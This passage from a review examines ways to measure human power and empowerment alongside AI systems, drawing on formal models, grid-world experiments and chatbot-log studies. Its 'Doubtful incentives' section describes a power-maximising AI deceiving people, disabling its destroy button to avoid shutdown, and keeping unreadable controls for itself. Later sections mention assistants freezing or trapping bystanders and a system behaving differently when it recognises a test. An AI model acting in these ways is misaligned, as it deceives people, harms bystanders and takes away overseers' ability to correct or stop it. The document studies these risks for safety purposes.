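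Commitments help people plan. In an example from the 2025 paper, a system can do one of two tasks and has two buttons. If the buttons have no labels, the person has to guess and has −1 bit. If the system does one of the tasks unasked, the person has 0 bits. If it labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a person who chooses perfectly has 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that, for a single, perfectly rational person, committing in advance to the best policy the system would otherwise follow never lowers the score. At the clinic with the secret codes, the system would have reason to fix one code and publish it.

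They also expect the system to follow social norms and usually to share resources equally. Equal sharing isn't guaranteed, because the measure penalizes unequal power, not unequal resources. If a person's power grows with the square of their resources, giving everything to one of two people can score higher than an even split.

Heitzig and Potham tested the approach in a small grid world. A person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door that only the robot could open. The robot didn't know the person's goal and treated every open square as a possible one. It first learned how the person would act to reach each goal, then learned a policy for itself with the person's power as its only reward. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The result shows that a robot with this objective can help a person without guessing what they want. However,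 the experiment included only one person, so it could not test how the system would share power among several people. For small models without loops, backward induction can calculate all the quantities exactly. For larger ones, Heitzig and Potham were less certain that the second phase of learning would settle on a stable policy.

### Doubtful incentives

An AI system can raise the measured power by deceiving people. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who each have one goal and can either cooperate or defect. If both defect, each attains their goal with a probability of 1/6. If both cooperate, each has a probability of 3/4. If only one cooperates, that person has a probability of 1/3 and the other has 1. When the two predict each other correctly, one cooperates and the other defects. But if the system makes each believe that the other will defect, both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1,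 this raises aggregate power from −3.32 to −1.83 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the better result might justify the deception, but also propose a penalty on false beliefs. The measure doesn't count the deception itself as a loss of power, as anyone who thinks that people need accurate information to be in control would.

The system might also resist permanent shutdown. In one model, a person can attain the equivalent of 100 goals with the system's help. At each step, there is a 1% chance that they would pause the system and a 1% chance they would destroy it. The system usually keeps the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently deprive the person of its help. If the chance of destruction is only 0.1%, it leaves both buttons working, provided the person could still attain the equivalent of at least 92 goals without it. The more people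 depend on the system, the stronger its reason to prevent them from shutting it down. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system plan as if it might fail or become corrupted, which would give it a reason to keep people less dependent.

A third example involves boxes full of switches, each of which controls some aspect of the world. Fewer than half of the switches in each box have labels that people can read. The system gives people the switches with readable labels and keeps the rest, since handing over switches that people can't use would only delay opening the next box. It therefore gains more power than they do. Heitzig and Potham write that it is debatable whether this is a problem if people gain power too. But Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and it would count as progress on the measure because the formula leaves out the system's own power.

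The system could also be paternalistic. If someone who can attain 100 goals asks for a pill that causes a permanent coma, the system supplies it only if the chance that they take it at each step is below about one in a million. The value it places on their future power outweighs almost any wish to have the option now.

Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether effects like these are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase aggregate human power. That reasoning depends on the measure being right. They also describe a more cautious use of the measure, which permits an action only if it keeps expected long-term power at or above the present level. As with relative reachability, past losses would then become part of the baseline unless a regulator kept the original level as the baseline.

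### Who writes the list of goals

A system could also improve its score by influencing the list of goals. Listing each brand as a goal, for example, would rank Copies above Before. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising individual power can manipulate the choice of goals, and they do not claim that individual power, goal revelation or empowerment is a safe objective on its own.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may come in many more variations than others, and suggest making every state a goal so that nobody has to choose which goals to list. This prevents anyone from tailoring the list, but it brings back the main fault of empowerment. In the example of the seven useless switches, each record of what has happened so far would become a goal. Without discounting, the policy that blocks everything the person cares about would score 9.2 bits, and the one that lets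 them reach any of their four real goals would score 4.8. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham had rejected single states as goals for complex settings because they seemed too specific and the scores would not behave well as the world model became more detailed.

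## What has been measured in simulations and among users

Most experimenters have worked in small simulated worlds, where they can choose the states, goals and baseline. Studies of real users cover far more people but record much less about what those people could have done.

### Assistants trained to widen someone's options

Early simulations tested whether an assistant could help someone without knowing their goal. In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent can reach an apple behind a door only while a helper stands on a switch. The helper gets no reward for the apple and learns only to increase the number or variety of states that the other agent can reach. Across three environments, these helpers did much better than other helpers trained without knowing the goal, and sometimes better than helpers trained on the other agent's reward.

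*AvE* compared assistants that maximise a person's empowerment with assistants that infer the person's goal. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks. With the person in the centre of the grid, the empowerment assistant succeeded in all 100 trials. The assistant that inferred the goal also always succeeded if it had only two goals to consider and one was right. Its success rate fell to 55% if the right goal was missing from its list, and to 50% if it considered every square. In the failures, the assistant had put a block on the goal, and the person waited beside it forever. When the assistant inferred the goal correctly, the person reached it in an average of 2.6 steps, compared with 4.8 with the empowerment assistant.

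These results did not carry over well to harder tasks. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* repeated the block experiment with up to ten blocks and added the cooking game Overcooked. The older empowerment method did worse than an assistant acting at random on all but the easiest block task. In one cramped kitchen, the older method scored 5, against 69 for the random assistant and 91 for the new method, which learns to estimate effective empowerment from experience. The cook was a program trained to imitate human players, not a real person.

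All three experiments judged the assistant by whether the person succeeded. *AvE* uses the example of a hallway full of heavy objects to show what this measure misses. A robot could clear a path or carry the person through, and both would count equally as success.

Later work moved from grids to language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a programming assistant to complete code only while the next words are predictable and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. They reasoned that an action cannot carry more information about the future than its own entropy, a measure of its unpredictability, so someone typing predictable code has little effective empowerment at that moment. But an unpredictable choice can also give the programmer little empowerment. A variable's name, for example,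 may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does, which is the problem of copies again.

Eighteen people then tried to solve a programming problem with this assistant and with an untrained one, without knowing which was which. Most of them (78%) said they preferred the trained assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person and people accepted 8.1% of them, while the untrained one made 333 and people accepted 6.2%. That works out at roughly 17 accepted suggestions against 21, so most people preferred the assistant that wrote less for them. The study recorded people's choices and preferences but did not test whether they could do more with one assistant than with the other.

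### When the assistant serves someone else

Yang and colleagues studied what happens to a bystander when an assistant helps someone else. They generated 400 layouts of a 5×5 grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each take the shortest route to a goal and get a new goal when they reach it. The assistant learns to help only the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment over the next three steps or by inferring the user's goal. Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 layouts in each row.

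| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| move any box | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. A more capable assistant was therefore not always worse for the bystander, and the effect of greater capability depended on the assistant's objective.

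The last row, where the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at any time, shows this most clearly. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that infers the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop it. An assistant that maximises empowerment assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's prospects, so it already expects some interference and has less reason to prevent it. This explanation is plausible but untested. The drop from 31% to 27% when freezing became possible could also be chance.

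In the layouts with the largest losses, assistants hindered the bystander in other ways, without knowing where the bystander wanted to go. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another that could also pull boxes built a narrow passage and stayed in it.

Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, using 110 new layouts in which people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. An assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52% of those 106, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. It also led the user to reach fewer goals. The sum weighted the two people equally, and Yang and colleagues note that their method doesn't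 determine whether it should. A plain sum also lets a large gain for one person outweigh a serious loss for the other. Heitzig and Potham's formula for aggregating across people limits this.

### How the baseline shapes the result

The baseline that Yang and colleagues call "no assistance" is an assistant that acts at random, and its actions can affect the bystander. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant leaves the box there because moving it never helps the user. A random assistant would probably move it eventually, so the bystander counts as disempowered. The bystander would not count as disempowered if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

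A random baseline can also hide losses. Suppose a regulator compared the clinic's system with one that assigned treatments by lottery, regardless of what patients asked for. Patients would have 0 bits of empowerment under the lottery and 0.33 in Override, so Override would count as a gain. In the grid, a random assistant that can freeze the bystander sometimes does so, which lowers the baseline for the trained assistant.

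Yang and colleagues count a bystander as disempowered if their empowerment is lower than under the baseline, a random assistant, by any amount. An assistant that affected the bystander purely by chance would therefore score about 50%. Four of the eight rates are within two standard errors of 50%, and the two lowest mean that bystanders usually did at least as well as with a random assistant. The 96% rate is strong evidence of systematic harm. The other rates show that bystanders often lose empowerment, but they are much weaker evidence about whether training the assistant made this more likely.

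Yang and colleagues' estimate of empowerment also differs from their definition. Under the definition, a bystander who always takes the shortest route would have almost no effective empowerment, like the patient who always asks for the drug. Their algorithm instead tries each possible first move equally often and has everyone, including the assistant, move at random from then on. The estimate is therefore closer to a measure of the bystander's options than of their choices, but it ignores what the assistant would do next. If the assistant freezes the bystander only when they approach the user, the estimate shows the loss once the bystander is frozen, but not while the threat of being frozen keeps them away.

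### The empowerment of AI agents

Relative disempowerment depends on how much power AI systems have as well as how much people have. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates the effective empowerment of AI agents that act through text, for example by browsing websites. Many sentences can describe the same state, so the method converts each description into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then learns how well an agent's actions predict what the agent will see later. In two small games where the exact empowerment is known, the estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

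In a test with simulated websites, agents with more empowerment generally did better in three of the four domains. An agent's empowerment also rose when it found a hidden password and logged in as an administrator. Valid entries scored 0.27 bits on average, and invalid ones scored slightly below zero, which is possible only because the method is approximate. A monitor could use such increases to detect when an AI system gains access to something important, without listing every dangerous action beforehand.

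The empowerment estimates also failed in ways that matter for measuring human power. One model left the simulated sites for the real internet in 40% of its attempts. There it saw many new pages and made no progress on its task, yet its estimated empowerment was high. In a simulated shop's customer service, the smallest models invented commands, and the variety of error messages they got back raised their scores. Applied to people, the same method would raise the score of a patient who got a different error message from every attempt to book surgery.

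### What chat logs show

Sharma and colleagues had a language model rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It rated the risk that Claude might distort what a user believes, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. Severe cases of each occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Severe distortion of beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more frequent in some areas, at about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health.

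Most of these figures describe a potential for harm, and signs of actual harm were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, in many cases acting on it. In 0.018%, they had acted in ways they regretted, typically by sending a message that Claude had written. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

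They also found that, in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase occurred within the riskiest topics too, so a change in topics does not fully explain it. But the people who rate conversations may have changed, or may have become more willing to talk about their problems. The trend cannot replace a comparison with similar people who did not use the chatbot.

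*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from 249,834 Claude conversations in April and May 2026. The user led and Claude assisted in 72% of them, while Claude did the work with little or no human input in 18%. This last share was 59% for making presentations and 5% for personal medical guidance.

Health therefore looks risky in one study and safe in the other, but the findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. Someone who describes their symptoms, asks follow-up questions and then does whatever Claude recommends has led the conversation but may have handed over the decision. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that keeping the final choice over whether to use an AI system's output does not by itself give a person control over the resulting action.

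Shao and colleagues' sample also leaves out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, where Claude acts as an agent, so it probably understates how much people delegate. To check the ratings, they labelled ten conversations by hand for each question and revised the model's instructions until its labels, which initially agreed with theirs 56% of the time, matched all ten. Because they used the same conversations to revise the instructions, the perfect match is weak evidence that the labels are accurate for the other quarter of a million.

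Neither study measures the options people have. A patient in Copies might discuss the five brands with Claude, understand the differences and pick one. That conversation would probably count as harmless under both studies' criteria, although the patient can no longer have surgery. In Override, the system would ignore the patient's request at the clinic, which would not appear in any chat log.

### Asking people how much control they have

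*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Most felt that AI had made them better able to shape their own lives. A parent in Singapore, for example, had learned enough about autism to judge whether their son's clinicians were competent. Under the capability approach, this is a gain because the parent can now use options that were already formally available.

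Errors did little to weaken participants' sense of empowerment. One business owner's chatbot said it would make her a presentation for investors, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because of everything else she thought it had done for her. Participants reported fewer gains in their ability to influence institutions than in getting tasks done or thinking clearly, and several felt powerless over what AI would do to society. The study recruited people who already used chatbots every day, so it cannot show how common such gains are.

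People can also get good results with an assistant that leaves them feeling less in control. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), people landed a simulated spacecraft with help from an automatic copilot. With the ordinary copilot they reached the landing site 68% of the time and crashed in only 3.6% of attempts, but they felt more in control with a version that intervened selectively. The researchers also asked players how much they thought their inputs had affected the craft's path. Since a computer can record both the inputs and the path, experiments like this could compare how much control people felt with how much they had.

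This is harder with a chatbot, because users do not know what it is trying to do. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) had 22 adults talk to a chatbot called Day for a month, then revealed the goal that Day had pursued in each conversation. Participants described control as something they negotiated with the chatbot from one message to the next. A patient in Copies who has never heard of surgery may feel entirely in control, and chatbot users may likewise feel more in control when they do not know the system's aims. Asking users to rate their control before and after such a disclosure would show how much their sense of control depends on not knowing those aims.

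### What measuring real opportunity sets would require

The table sorts the studies by what they observe and what they compare it with.

| Study | What it observes | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Franzmeyer and colleagues, *AvE*, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* | whether the assisted agent succeeds | other assistants |
| Ellis and colleagues | choices and stated preferences | an untrained assistant |
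| Yang and colleagues | options, in a simulation | a random assistant |
| Song and colleagues | an AI agent's choices and their effects | other AI agents |
| Sharma and colleagues | choices and possible distortions in single conversations | earlier months, for the trend only |
| Shao and colleagues | choices: who leads a conversation | other kinds of task |
| Beacock and colleagues | reported control | participants' own recollections |
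| *Shared Autonomy with IDA* | success and reported control | other ways of sharing control |
| *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* | reported control | none |

Only Yang and colleagues come close to observing options, and they do so in a grid with 25 squares. Household surveys like those used in research on capabilities do not measure options either. The Italian data that Farina and colleagues analysed, for example, record how people were living but not what else they could have done.

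At the clinic, a measurer would first need to list the options patients have. The measurer could use the clinic's own list, ask patients which treatments they think they could have, and send test patients to request each treatment. Comparing the three results would show how patients are losing options. If surgery is on the clinic's list but few patients mention it, patients lack information. If patients know about surgery but the test requests fail, the system is overriding them.

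The number of test requests needed depends on how often the system interferes. In Override, a request succeeds two times out of three, so eight requests have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. If the system sent only one request in a hundred to the lottery, about 450 requests would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Ordinary records are less efficient because they contain few requests for treatments that few people want. If 5% of patients ask for surgery, the clinic needs records of about 160 patients to get eight such requests. The records must also include what each patient asked for as well as what they received.

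Measuring disempowerment also requires a baseline. The simplest is an inventory made before the AI system arrives, but other things may change at the same time, such as the price of a drug. A health service could instead introduce the system at randomly chosen clinics first and compare them with the rest. The comparison works only while some clinics don't have the system, and works less well if patients or doctors move between clinics. Measuring the baseline early is important because no later study can recover what people could do before they came to rely on the system.

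The next step is to model how the system would respond to requests that nobody has made yet, since logs do not contain them. A developer can give copies of the same AI system thousands of different requests under identical conditions, which is impossible with a human decision-maker such as a doctor. However, the results apply only to the version tested, and a system that can recognise a test might follow test patients' requests but ignore those of real patients.

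Outsiders would need access to do any of this. Shao and colleagues received summaries of groups of conversations and could not study how individual conversations developed. Sharma and colleagues could not follow users from one conversation to the next. Privacy is a good reason for both limits, but they prevent anyone from establishing whether a person's options shrank over a year.

### Votes and bargaining

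Even a complete list of each person's options would miss power that people hold only as a group. Suppose 1,001 patients decide by majority vote whether the clinic keeps offering surgery. By the Banzhaf index, each patient has a 2.5% chance of being decisive, so each patient's menu contains 1.025 outcomes on average. If an AI system takes over the decision, this average falls to 1. The patients' joint menu shrinks from two outcomes to one, so the group loses all control over the decision even though each patient's own menu barely changes.

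The same happens with bargaining. Suppose the clinic has 100 nurses and needs at least 60 to stay open, so any 41 can close it by striking. An AI system then takes over enough work that the clinic needs only ten. Each nurse can still choose to work or strike, but now 91 have to strike together to close the clinic. If it no longer needs any nurses, no strike can close it. Kulveit and colleagues fear this kind of loss for whole societies, and it would not show up in chat logs or lists of individual options.

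A measurer could treat the group as a single player and record the options open to it, or find the smallest group that can block a decision. For the nurses, the size of that smallest group rises from 41 to 91. Calculating this size would require data on staffing, voting rules and the legal right to strike, which are easier to obtain than people's private conversations. Adding up individual scores is not a substitute, because it can miss what people are able to do together. For example, in a grid world where a heavy box moves only if two people push it the same way at once, each person would seem to have little power over the box if the measure assumed that the other moved at random.

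It is hard to judge how well people would coordinate. Treating all 1,001 patients as one player assumes that they could agree on what they want and act on it, while treating each one separately assumes that they never could. Past turnout and strikes give some evidence of where a real group falls between these extremes. AI systems may also change how well people coordinate, by helping them organise or by giving each of them different advice, so a measurer would have to re-estimate a group's ability to coordinate after the system arrives.
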